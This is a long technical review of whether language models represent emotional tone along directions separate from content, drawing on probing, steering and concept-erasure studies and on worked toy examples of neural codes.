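In one experiment, two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they saw them. Researchers tested their memory by either recognition or recall, which made 24 combinations of first object, second object and type of test. A large proportion of the 237 prefrontal neurons studied had non-linear mixed selectivity. One neuron, for example, responded to a particular object when it came first, and did so more strongly when the test was recognition.

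The researchers then added noise to the data so that no neuron had a different average response to the two types of test. A linear decoder that used all the neurons could still identify the type of test, and its accuracy rose as the monkeys had more to remember. The researchers estimated that, with enough neurons, a linear readout could sort the 24 combinations into two groups in any of the roughly 16.8 million possible ways. If each neuron had responded to only a single aspect, fewer than 256 of those groupings would have been possible. Non-linear mixing in single neurons therefore made more information available to linear readouts.

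It gives another reason for Olah's doubt about what successful probes prove, because a decoder that can learn any grouping will succeed even on features that the brain doesn't represent as such.

### Training on some conditions and testing on others

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used a stricter test than ordinary decoding. Researchers ordinarily train a decoder on some trials from every condition and test it on other trials from the same conditions. Bernardi and colleagues instead trained the decoder on some conditions and tested it on conditions left out of training, and they called its accuracy there cross-condition generalisation performance. Training a tone probe on texts about cats and testing it on texts about taxes is a test of this kind.

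The table compares the two tests on the small codes above and on a code in which each of the four combinations of tone and subject has its own neuron.

| Code | Neurons that respond to both tone and content | Best probe, all texts | Probe trained on cats, tested on taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neurons, *t* **u** + *c* **v** | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Two neurons, *c* and *t* × *c* | 1 of 2 | 75% | 0% |
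| One neuron per combination | 4 of 4 | 100% | 50% (a guess) |

Neither result can be predicted from the number of shared neurons. Only the test on a new subject shows whether a code has one direction for joy or separate neurons for joyful text about cats and joyful text about taxes.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, in the hippocampus and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Two sets of rules determined the correct action for each image and whether it earned a reward. The rules switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys had to infer from recent trials which set, or context, applied. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to the context, the reward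 and the action.

Just before an image appeared, ordinary decoders could decode most of the 35 groupings of the previous trial's conditions, but very few groupings passed the stricter test. Context and reward did best and passed in all three brain areas. Action passed in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could decode it there.

The contrast was sharpest just after the image appeared, when an ordinary decoder identified the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder tested on new conditions did no better than chance. The area encoded the context, but not along a direction that stayed the same across conditions.

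When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower than on correct trials, measured before the image appeared. The ordinary decoder's accuracy did not change significantly.

Bernardi and colleagues found a similar result in an artificial network, which they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. From the network's last hidden layer, ordinary decoders could read almost perfectly all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four, but only the two splits it was trained to report passed the cross-condition test. A network can evidently develop a common direction for a feature that it needs for its output. Tone is such a feature for a language model that has to continue an angry text angrily.

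### Why a failed test is hard to interpret

Passing the test on many new subjects is good evidence that tone is separable. A failure is harder to interpret, because a probe can fail even when tone is separable, and not only by relying on telltale words like "purring". Consider three neurons that hold the tone *t*, the subject *c* and the product *s* × *t* × *c*, where *s* is a fixed number. The first neuron always gives the tone, so tone is linearly separable for any *s*. But for cats the first and third neurons both go up with joy, so a probe trained only on cats gives them weights of 1 and *s*. For taxes the third neuron goes down with joy, and a joyful text scores 1 − *s*². With *s* = 0.5, the score is 0.75 and the probe passes. With *s* = 2, the score is −3 and the probe gets every text about taxes wrong. Training the probe on both subjects solves the problem.

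Bernardi and colleagues note that oblique directions can also make a probe fail, as the "cat" and "happy" vectors show. Along the "happy" representation vector, calm texts about cats score 0.5 and happy ones score 1.5, so a probe trained only on these texts has its threshold halfway between, at 1. A happy text that is not about cats scores exactly 1, so the probe can't classify it, even though another probe could classify every text correctly.

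Language models do fail such tests for some features. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes for truthfulness, each trained on one task, transferred poorly to others. Probes did better on each other's tasks when their directions were more similar (a correlation of 0.59). Each probe may have relied partly on signals specific to its own task, as in the example with three neurons. Training on more tasks might help, but in earlier work that the paper cites, probes trained on two tasks at once still failed on a third.

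## The case that tone is separable in geometry but coupled in use

People who hold the third position accept that tone has its own direction but doubt that anyone can change tone alone, because later layers may use it to determine what the model says. They can argue that networks infer tone from content, that later layers can use the two together, and that training networks to predict human text rewards them for doing so.

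### Tone worked out from content

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message from a user who has just taken the painkiller Tylenol, feels great and wants help getting more. The versions differed only in the dose, a safe 1,000 milligrams or a life-threatening 8,000. The researchers then projected the model's activations onto the emotion vector for "terrified", which they had obtained by averaging activations over stories.

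Early layers showed no clear gap in the "terrified" reading at the digit that differed between the prompts. In later layers the reading was higher for the overdose, and the gap was largest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. When Sofroniew and colleagues increased the dose in steps, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell.

The user's words are equally cheerful in both versions, and the number 8 is no more alarming than 1 on its own. The network has to combine the number with the unit and the drug to represent alarm. That alarm is also related to the tone of the reply. Across eight other prompts, emotion readings at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

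Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes changing a model's internal features for how a person in a story appraises a situation. Strengthening the feature for self-agency, the sense that the person caused the event, made the model infer guilt instead of sadness.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, kept the topic fixed and changed the outcome. In one example, a person is accepted into a PhD programme, is rejected from it, or, in the neutral version, receives an email about it. Compared with the neutral version, good news made words like "congratulations" more likely and bad news made them less likely in 69% to 85% of the situations, depending on the model. A model that responded only to the topic would have shifted the same way both times.

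The computation sometimes happens early. Venkatesh places the effect of bad news in the early layers of three small models, perhaps because "rejected" is negative in almost any sentence, whereas 8,000 needs a context such as "mg of Tylenol" to be alarming. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports that the open model Gemma-4-E4B encodes an emotion's pleasantness in its early layers, while Apertus-8B, also open, builds up this encoding gradually through its late layers.

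This evidence shows that content determines tone, but the third position also requires that tone affect content. The first doesn't imply the second, just as a speedometer's needle depends on the car's speed but moving the needle doesn't change that speed.

### A neuron that uses both directions

It is also easy to build a network in which tone helps decide content. In the layer of four neurons, let the direction **u** = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 store how alarmed a message's tone is, *t*, and let **v** = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 store how strongly its content points to an overdose, *c*. A neuron in the next layer makes the model tell the user to call a doctor whenever *c* + 0.5*t* exceeds 1. The neuron needs only a single projection onto **v** + 0.5**u** = (0.75, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25) to do this.

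| Content *c* | Tone *t* | *c* + 0.5*t* | Does the model act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 (removed) | 0.8 | No |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0 (removed) | 1.5 | Yes |

In the first row, the activation vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), and ablating the tone direction changes it to (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4). A content probe gives 0.8 for both vectors, so the edit has left the content intact, but the user no longer gets the advice.

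Removing the tone changes the decision only when *c* lies between 0.5 and 1. If the values of *c* in a researcher's test messages were spread evenly from 0 to 2, removing the tone would change a quarter of the decisions. If all the messages were as clear as the one with *c* = 1.5, it would change none, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores tone.

The example doesn't show that real networks are coupled in this way, since the weight on tone could equally be zero. Networks hold plenty of information that they don't use. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing a property that probes could read often left a model's predictions unchanged.

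### What predicting human text rewards

Training gives a reason to expect a weight above zero. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and what people write depends on how they feel. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. A model will predict the character's next move better if it takes the emotion into account. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) cites psychological findings that good moods help creative thinking, that too much arousal harms performance, and that insecurity can lead to conflicted decisions. Models may have picked up similar patterns from text written by people in these states.

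Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, looked for such a dependence where the wording could not explain it. Without steering, a model described its visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had the model process the finished text again while they added a direction for pleasant or unpleasant feelings only at the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

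In five of the seven models tested, the more pleasant the added feeling, the more the model favoured that zone, although the wording was identical. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. The models seem to have treated the feeling as a property of the zone. Berg and Kaiser tested three models with passages describing visits by someone called Maya, and the effect was about as large. Steering also shifted the models' predictions of what a third person, who had been to neither zone, would choose.

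The names gave the model no reason to prefer either zone, so even a slight influence could decide its choice. All the cases were borderline, like those in the threshold example. The result doesn't show that tone would outweigh a good reason.

Berg and Kaiser's results also complicate the argument from human text. When they repeated the test on versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training, the version that had only learned to predict text barely showed the effect. The effect grew mainly during preference optimisation, when a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. If human text alone taught models to let feelings guide choices, the effect should have been there from the start. However, the text-prediction version hardly responded to pleasant or unpleasant *wording* either, so it may not have treated the question as a choice at all.

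### Reading, editing and consequences

Claims that tone is "independent" of content can mean three things, each of which includes the one before:

- **Independent reading:** tone is linearly separable from content.
- **Independent editing:** in addition, a researcher can change the tone at a layer and leave the content there as it was.
- **Independent consequences:** in addition, the model still reaches the same conclusions after such an edit.

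*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns against using correlations, such as a successful probe, to support claims about interventions, such as the claim that two features can be edited independently or have independent consequences.

The code with one neuron per combination shows how probes can read tone correctly even when an edit to tone fails. Its four neurons stand for joyful cats, joyful taxes, angry cats and angry taxes, in that order. The probe (1, 1, −1, −1) reads the tone of all four, and (1, −1, 1, −1) reads the subject. Adding (1, 0, −1, 0) turns the pattern for angry cats into the one for joyful cats. Adding the same vector to the pattern for angry taxes gives (1, 0, −1, 1), which no text produces. The active neurons are now those for joyful cats and angry taxes, but the probes still return "joyful" and "taxes",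 so an experimenter who checked the edit only with probes would miss the damage.

Real models also show gaps between detecting a property and controlling it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the small model Gemma 2-2B-it about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Yet when the researchers steered the model with the average difference in activations between the two kinds, it refused less often and made up more answers. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that the best vector for detecting a mathematical concept doesn't make a model write the word for it, and that the vector that does is only weakly useful for detecting the concept.

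A failed edit may just mean that the researcher picked the wrong direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features closest to a truth probe's direction need not be the ones the model uses. They found more of the features that mattered when they took into account how active each one was.

The step from editing to consequences fails in the first two rows of the threshold table. Berg and Kaiser may have seen the same thing in real models. They checked whether steering had changed what the models remembered about the zones by asking for the first passage about a zone, word for word. Recall stayed accurate in most models as the steering grew stronger, but became much worse in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-24B. Where recall stayed accurate, steering changed the choice but seems to have left the content intact.

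In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in sentiment, subject area, tense and voice (active or passive), and ran them through two small models. The linear probe for each of these concepts was accurate on that concept and no better than chance on the others. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation vector as a longer list of mostly inactive features, and strengthened the feature most closely tied to each concept.

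Probes at the last layer showed that strengthening one feature often changed other concepts. Mueller and colleagues divided the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. The average ratio lay between 0.25 and 0.84, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect, though each could be small. The researchers set the features to five times their normal maximum, which may have caused some of the disruption. The experiment also doesn't show whether the edit itself altered other concepts or later layers spread its effects.

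When the researchers strengthened two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. This rules out an interaction between the two features, but it doesn't show that they are independent. In the threshold example, tone and content also add up, and the decision still depends on both.

Some properties do seem to be adjustable without affecting others. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that controls whether Gemma wraps its output in formatting marks. Adding it removed the marks from the answers to all 32 test questions, and every answer was still correct. Tone might work like formatting, as the separability view predicts. But the questions were easy sums like 73 + 28, so this test too could have missed a dependence that affects only borderline cases.

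### A learned weight

Defenders of separability can reply that the 0.5 in the threshold example is a learned weight, not a limit set by the code. Setting it to zero changes the neuron's projection from (0.75, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25) to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) without changing any activation vector. A similar change can't fix the pentagon example, because two different texts there can have the same activation vector.

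OLMo's development fits this reply. Berg and Kaiser computed a direction for pleasant feelings at each stage of training and found that the directions were nearly identical, while the effect on choices grew. Training evidently changed how the model used the direction far more than it changed the direction itself. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using training to weaken such links, for example by teaching models not to associate failing software tests with desperation. They also propose training models to disagree honestly but warmly, so that a kind tone doesn't come with flattery.

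In the OLMo evidence so far, though, training strengthened a dependence, and removing one may be harder. It may also have drawbacks. Alarm at 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol is useful if it helps the model give the right advice, and Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing all negative emotions could leave a model unable to recognise situations that deserve concern.

The reply is that being able to adjust a weight doesn't help someone who wants to make a finished model calmer without retraining it. With the weights fixed, changing the tone may also change every decision that depends on it.

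Editing the tone only after the model has used it might avoid this problem. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's preferences among 64 activities with its emotion readings. The correlation was similar across layers, but steering strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers. An edit in later layers might therefore change the wording without changing the choice.

But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Berg and Kaiser also had models write their descriptions under steering, then process the same words again without steering. In OLMo, the pleasant or unpleasant wording alone shifted the choice. So an edit to the late layers that makes the first sentence of a reply angrier can still affect the middle layers when the model processes that sentence to write the second.

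## Whether tone lies along the same directions whatever the subject

The three positions differ first on whether an emotion keeps the same direction when the subject changes. If superposition binds tone to content, anger about taxes and anger about cats should move the activation vector in different directions, and a probe built on one should fail on the other. The other two positions predict a common direction for anger and differ only on what the network does with it.

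### How averaging cancels the subject

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for common directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 205,200 stories, twelve for each pairing of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They averaged each story's activation vectors from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed from each emotion vector the directions that account for half of the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

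The subtraction cancels the subject only if every emotion has stories on the same topics. Suppose the average activation vector for stories with emotion *e* and topic *p* is **m** + **a**ₑ + **b**ₚ + **r**ₑₚ, where **m** is common to all stories, **a**ₑ comes from the emotion, **b**ₚ comes from the topic, and **r**ₑₚ is specific to the combination, like the refund in a joyful story about taxes. Averaging over topics and subtracting the average across emotions removes **m** and **b**ₚ exactly. This leaves **a**ₑ and the average of the **r**ₑₚ terms, both relative to the other emotions. If the **r**ₑₚ terms for different topics are unrelated, averaging over 100 topics shrinks them to about a tenth of their size. With taxes as the only topic, they would stay at full size, and the vector for joy would partly represent refunds. A theme that the **r**ₑₚ terms share across topics, such as good news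 in joyful stories, does not shrink however many topics there are.

Averages can also hide entanglement. In the earlier two-neuron code, which held *c* and *t* × *c*, the average over cats and taxes is zero for both joyful and angry texts, so this procedure would produce no vector. In a code with one neuron per combination, it would produce a vector for joy with a small entry for each of the 100 joyful topics. That vector would work on stories about those topics but fail on a joyful text about anything else. The existence of emotion vectors is therefore weaker evidence for a common direction than their success on texts unlike the stories used to compute them.

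The need for the last step suggests that the raw vectors overlapped with directions along which neutral text varies. The step makes each emotion vector perpendicular to those directions so that it no longer responds to them, just as the "happy" probe didn't respond to "cat" in the example with vectors 60° apart. This kind of interference is linear, because one fixed correction reduces it in every text. No fixed correction would help if tone and content were non-linearly entangled. The step can't remove a confound that is absent from neutral text, such as good news, and it doesn't correct for the lesser directions that make up the other half of the variance. The main findings also held without the step.

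### What the emotion vectors respond to

The 171 vectors differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. This first principal component accounts for 26% of the variance, and the second accounts for 15%. Sofroniew and colleagues compared both components with people's ratings of 45 of the emotions from an earlier study. An emotion's position on the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with its valence, or how pleasant people rated it. Its position on the second had a correlation of 0.66 with its arousal, or intensity. More than half of the variance lies in other directions, so valence and arousal can't replace the individual vectors.

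This arrangement describes how emotions relate to one another, and word choice alone could produce much of it. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this, and Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested it on Google's open model Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell averaged the starting vectors of the stories' tokens, before any layer had processed them. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.99 two-thirds of the way through the model. The correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was already 0.48 and rose to 0.72. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so the layers had to compute most of it.

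Tests that compare identical words in different contexts are therefore more informative. In one prompt, a user says that a marriage has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in the same words. In Claude's early layers, the reading along the "happy" direction differed at "good" and "hard" but hardly at all over the party plans. In late layers, the difference persisted over the party plans and was pronounced just before the reply, so the same direction reflected a difference in tone that the words about the party did not contain.

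Negation gives a similar result. At the emotion word itself, early-layer readings were similar whether the user was described as feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had fallen to nearly zero. A probe may therefore measure emotional vocabulary in an early layer and something closer to tone in a late one.

The emotion readings also depend on which person a word refers to. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sixteen scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, and followed each scenario with a sentence that mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" reading was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

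The researchers randomly assigned an emotion to each speaker in a dialogue and computed separate vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and the emotion of the other party. For the same emotion, these two vectors were nearly at right angles, so a probe for the speaker's anger would largely miss the listener's. The direction changes only with the role, since the vectors for the current speaker were very similar whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or a character called "Person 1". Anger seems to involve at least two features here, each with its own fixed direction.

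### Replications in open models

Hollowell's study is the closest replication. It followed the original procedure wherever Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed it, using 205,200 new stories that Claude wrote on the same 100 topics. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, and none used its name. The version of Gemma in the study had only learned to predict text, so its emotion directions can't have come from training as an assistant.

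*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used a smaller design of nine stories per emotion and forty neutral texts. One set of stories came from Apertus-8B and another from Gemma-4-E4B, and both models processed both sets. Nine stories can't cover 100 topics, so the effect of subject cancels less completely. The table gives the correlations with human ratings. For the two smaller models, it gives the best result from any layer and either set of stories, which somewhat inflates their figures.

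| Model | Stories per emotion | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The valence result holds in all four models, but the arousal result is fragile. In both smaller models, the correlation for arousal exceeded 0.4 only on the stories by Gemma, and it did not exceed 0.21 on those by Apertus. Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated either, despite the nearly identical figure. The correlation appeared only in later layers, and it fell to a median of 0.43 when Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions.

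The direction for valence also changed from layer to layer. In Apertus, on its own stories, the cosine between the valence directions of two different layers never exceeded 0.49 in absolute value, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* acknowledges that these directions may be noise. Each layer can have its own probe, so valence can be linearly separable even if its direction changes between layers. But the direction must stay the same when the text changes, and the way researchers elicit an emotion can shift it. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses only passages that describe an emotion in the third person, because earlier work in the same programme found that role-play and first-person writing shifted the direction.

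Hollowell also applied the vectors to 47,274 documents unrelated to the stories. The passages with the highest readings were mostly emotional, but for 53% of the vectors the single token with the highest reading was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Many of the numbers belonged to placeholders for people's names, which fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that sentiment is concentrated at names and punctuation. Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors pick out meaningful words more often than chance. Some high readings are harder to explain, such as a patent for a combustion engine that was among the strongest passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Still, a reading averaged over a passage is more trustworthy than a reading at one token.

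### Other languages, other texts and no emotion words

Reichman and colleagues controlled for subject differently, using neutral sentences that a previous project had rewritten in several emotions, so that emotion was the main difference between versions. They found the directions of greatest variation from these sentences, then turned to eight datasets of human-written text, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

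For each emotion, they compared the average activation vector in the rewritten sentences with the average in the new texts. The mean cosine ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 across models and was about as high in other languages as in English. Yet linear probes restricted to the directions from the rewritten sentences identified the emotion of the new texts only 39% to 47% of the time, which is above chance but far from reliable.

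Average vectors can agree closely even when individual texts vary widely around them. A cosine of 0.9 may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because all activation vectors in a layer can share a large component. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) compared average emotion vectors across two kinds of text. In a Llama model with about one billion parameters, the cosine was 0.940 for matching emotions and 0.938 for mismatched ones. In a Llama model with eight billion, the figures were 0.887 and 0.780. By this measure, only the larger model shows a clear sign of a shared direction for each emotion.

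The probes' accuracy could also be low simply because emotion labels for short texts are hard to predict by any method. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked three models to pick the right label for Reddit comments from a list of 28, and even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, was right only 21% of the time. If a model has not recognised the tone of a text, a probe is unlikely to recover it.

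Keeman's main experiment used 96 vignettes that conveyed emotion without emotion words, covering eight emotions with three topics each. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph stands beside a small urn. The experiment also used 80 ordinary texts with phrases like "I was devastated". In six models, Keeman trained linear probes on one kind of text and tested them on the other. Keeman scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe scores a text with the right emotion above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

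Probes trained on the ordinary texts scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, and probes trained on the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the ordinary texts. The probes trained on ordinary texts did worst in the smallest models, presumably because they relied more on emotion words there. These results are good evidence that tone has directions in common across very different wordings, and they count against the idea that each kind of text has its own arbitrary code. However, the two sets of texts were not matched by subject.

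Keeman also tested directly whether the models mainly represented topics. If they did, they should represent grief over a death more like other texts about death than like grief over a ruined career. None of the 48 results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But with four vignettes for each combination of emotion and topic, the test could easily have missed a real effect, so it supports neither side.

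Choi and Weber provide some further evidence from Reddit comments on mixed subjects. For every pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on a model's activations for some of the comments and tested it on others. In Gemma-2-9B, the average accuracy was above 90% at every layer, against 50% for guessing. In Mistral-7B, it ranged from about 55% to 89%. These were easy cases, however, because Choi and Weber used only comments that the model had labelled correctly and recorded its activations while it was doing the labelling task.

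### Tone in more than one dimension

Some features may need more than one direction even when they aren't entangled with others. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months of the year around another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to count forwards from a given day or month.

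Any two features together take up two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a stricter definition of a multidimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or parts that are not active together, like breeds of dog. The circle formed by the days of the week cannot be split either way. A day's horizontal position on the circle leaves only one or two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates are not independent. They are also active together, because most days need both.

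A linear probe can still read a day from the circle. Adjacent days are about 51° apart. If the circle has radius 1 and the probe vector points at Monday, Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score cos 51° ≈ 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. A probe can also detect the weekend, because a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days. But no line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, and no single direction puts all seven in order from first to last.

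Tone could take up two dimensions. Suppose joy lies at (1, 1), calm at (1, −1), anger at (−1, 1) and sadness at (−1, −1), where the first number is pleasantness and the second intensity. Reading tone then takes two probe vectors instead of one, but the same two work for texts about cats and texts about taxes. Tone would be non-linearly entangled with content only if the arrangement depended on the subject. If it turned by 180° for texts about taxes, a joyful text about taxes would land where a sad text about cats does. The number of dimensions doesn't determine whether tone is entangled, since even a single number can be entangled if joy raises it for cats and lowers it for taxes.

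Engels and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote. Their circles are linear in that they lie in a flat subspace with few dimensions, and non-linear only in that they need more than one dimension. They therefore revise the superposition hypothesis to treat the activation vector as a sum of features, each with one or more dimensions, in subspaces nearly at right angles to one another. Under this hypothesis, tone and content could occupy separate subspaces.

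Choi and Weber report a V shape, which is the nearest thing to a curved representation of tone. Neutral texts lie at the point of the V, and pleasant and unpleasant emotions spread out along its two arms, probably because more pleasant or unpleasant emotions are also more intense. To measure the curvature, Choi and Weber compared the straight-line distance between two emotions with the distance along a chain of close neighbours. In Gemma-2-9B, the chain was between 1.0 and 1.8 times as long as the straight line for the middle 80% of comparisons. When they reduced the representations to one dimension, a method that follows the curve kept neighbours together better than one that does not. With two or more dimensions, the two methods did about equally well.

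Choi and Weber conclude that a purely linear account is insufficient, though they describe the space as almost Euclidean and find linear analysis adequate for most purposes. The V makes it hard to place tone on a single scale from bad to good, but tone can still be separated from content, because a V fits in a flat plane and two fixed probe vectors are enough to identify any position on it.

### The strong and weak hypotheses

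Researchers often cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify searching for tone directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way.

The strong version is false. Besides the circles for days and months, Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table. They also cite an older type of network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. Fixed probes can read a circle because it lies in a plane, but no flat cut can separate an inner layer from an outer one that surrounds it. In other cases, researchers looked for a linear representation and found none. Two models represented the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the one between a company and its chief executive, apparently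 because the training texts mention companies and their chief executives together less often.

None of these counterexamples concerns tone. The survey lists sentiment among the features with a linear representation, based on film reviews in three small models and on shifts from negative to positive text in four others. This gives some support to the view that tone is separable from content, but sentiment is only the contrast between good and bad, so the evidence doesn't establish the same for fear or calm.

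The weak version helps little here because it is true if even one feature has a direction. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". They also warn that researchers who try only linear methods can't rule out that a non-linear method might do better. Most studies of emotion vectors have this weakness. A fairer comparison would test a linear and a non-linear probe on the same texts, about subjects absent from both probes' training data.

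### An emotion that nobody expresses

Sofroniew and colleagues found one possible case of non-linear coding. Their emotion vectors track whatever emotion matters at the current point in the text. To test whether the model also keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion while the character talks about something else, they generated dialogues in which an introduction gave a character one of fifteen emotions. The character then expressed the emotion, hid it or had no occasion to show it. They trained a linear classifier to identify the emotion across all three kinds of dialogue and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data.

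The classifier was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it and 83% when the conversation was about other people's feelings. It did worst, at 39%, when the topic was neutral, though guessing would be right only 7% of the time. It failed on ordinary documents, where its readings were very low overall and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A high score on held-out data from the same source is therefore poor evidence of a general direction. Bernardi and colleagues tested their decoders on new conditions for the same reason.

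Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model either represents it non-linearly or leaves it in the vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens. Attention brings information from those tokens to the current one, and the rise in the "calm" reading at "her" may be an example. An emotion stored this way would not be entangled with content in the current activation vector, because it would be absent from that vector until attention retrieved it. The search would also be expected to fail if the model keeps no lasting state.

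Tone is the emotional colouring of a text, so it does not include an emotion that a character never shows. Even if a model encoded such hidden emotions non-linearly, the tone of its reply would still be readable along a fixed direction. The non-linear code could, however, prevent researchers from removing anger from the model. If they edited the activation vector at only one token, attention could later bring the anger back from unedited tokens.

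## What linear erasure removes and what it leaves

A probe that detects anger along one direction may miss information about anger that the activation vector holds along other directions. Concept erasure goes further by editing the activation vectors until no classifier of a given kind can identify the angry texts. Researchers can then measure how the edit affected the content. If superposition makes tone inseparable from content, removing all of the tone should damage the content too.

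Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a concept, removed the direction it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left, repeating this until the classifiers could no longer predict the concept. One use they suggested was a classifier that judges how formal a text is while ignoring its topic.

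Each round of INLP removes at least one dimension, and most rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the average vectors of two groups. This blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Most of INLP's further effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues attributed these effects to the lost dimensions.

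### Equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough. They define a set of activation vectors as linearly guarding a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss used to train most probes. They proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. Giving joyful and angry texts the same average activation vector is therefore enough to hide the difference between them from linear probes.

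A linear predictor can't beat a constant guess under a convex loss if every group of texts has the same average vector. Its average output over the joyful texts, for example, equals its output for the average joyful vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average output. The predictor therefore can't do better than if every text had its group's average vector, and if those averages are equal, it would give every text the same output. Conversely, if the averages differ, putting a small weight on the direction between them lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess.

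The theorem also implies that linear erasure can miss tone. In the two-neuron code that holds *c* and *t* × *c*, joyful and angry texts already have the same average activations, so erasure leaves the code, and the tone in it, unchanged.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits can make the tones' average activations equal. An edit that multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant does so exactly when the matrix sends the differences between those averages to zero. With *k* tones, at most *k* − 1 of these differences are linearly independent, so erasing all 171 emotions in the stories by Sofroniew and colleagues would require removing at most 170 dimensions, about 4% of a 4,096-dimensional layer.

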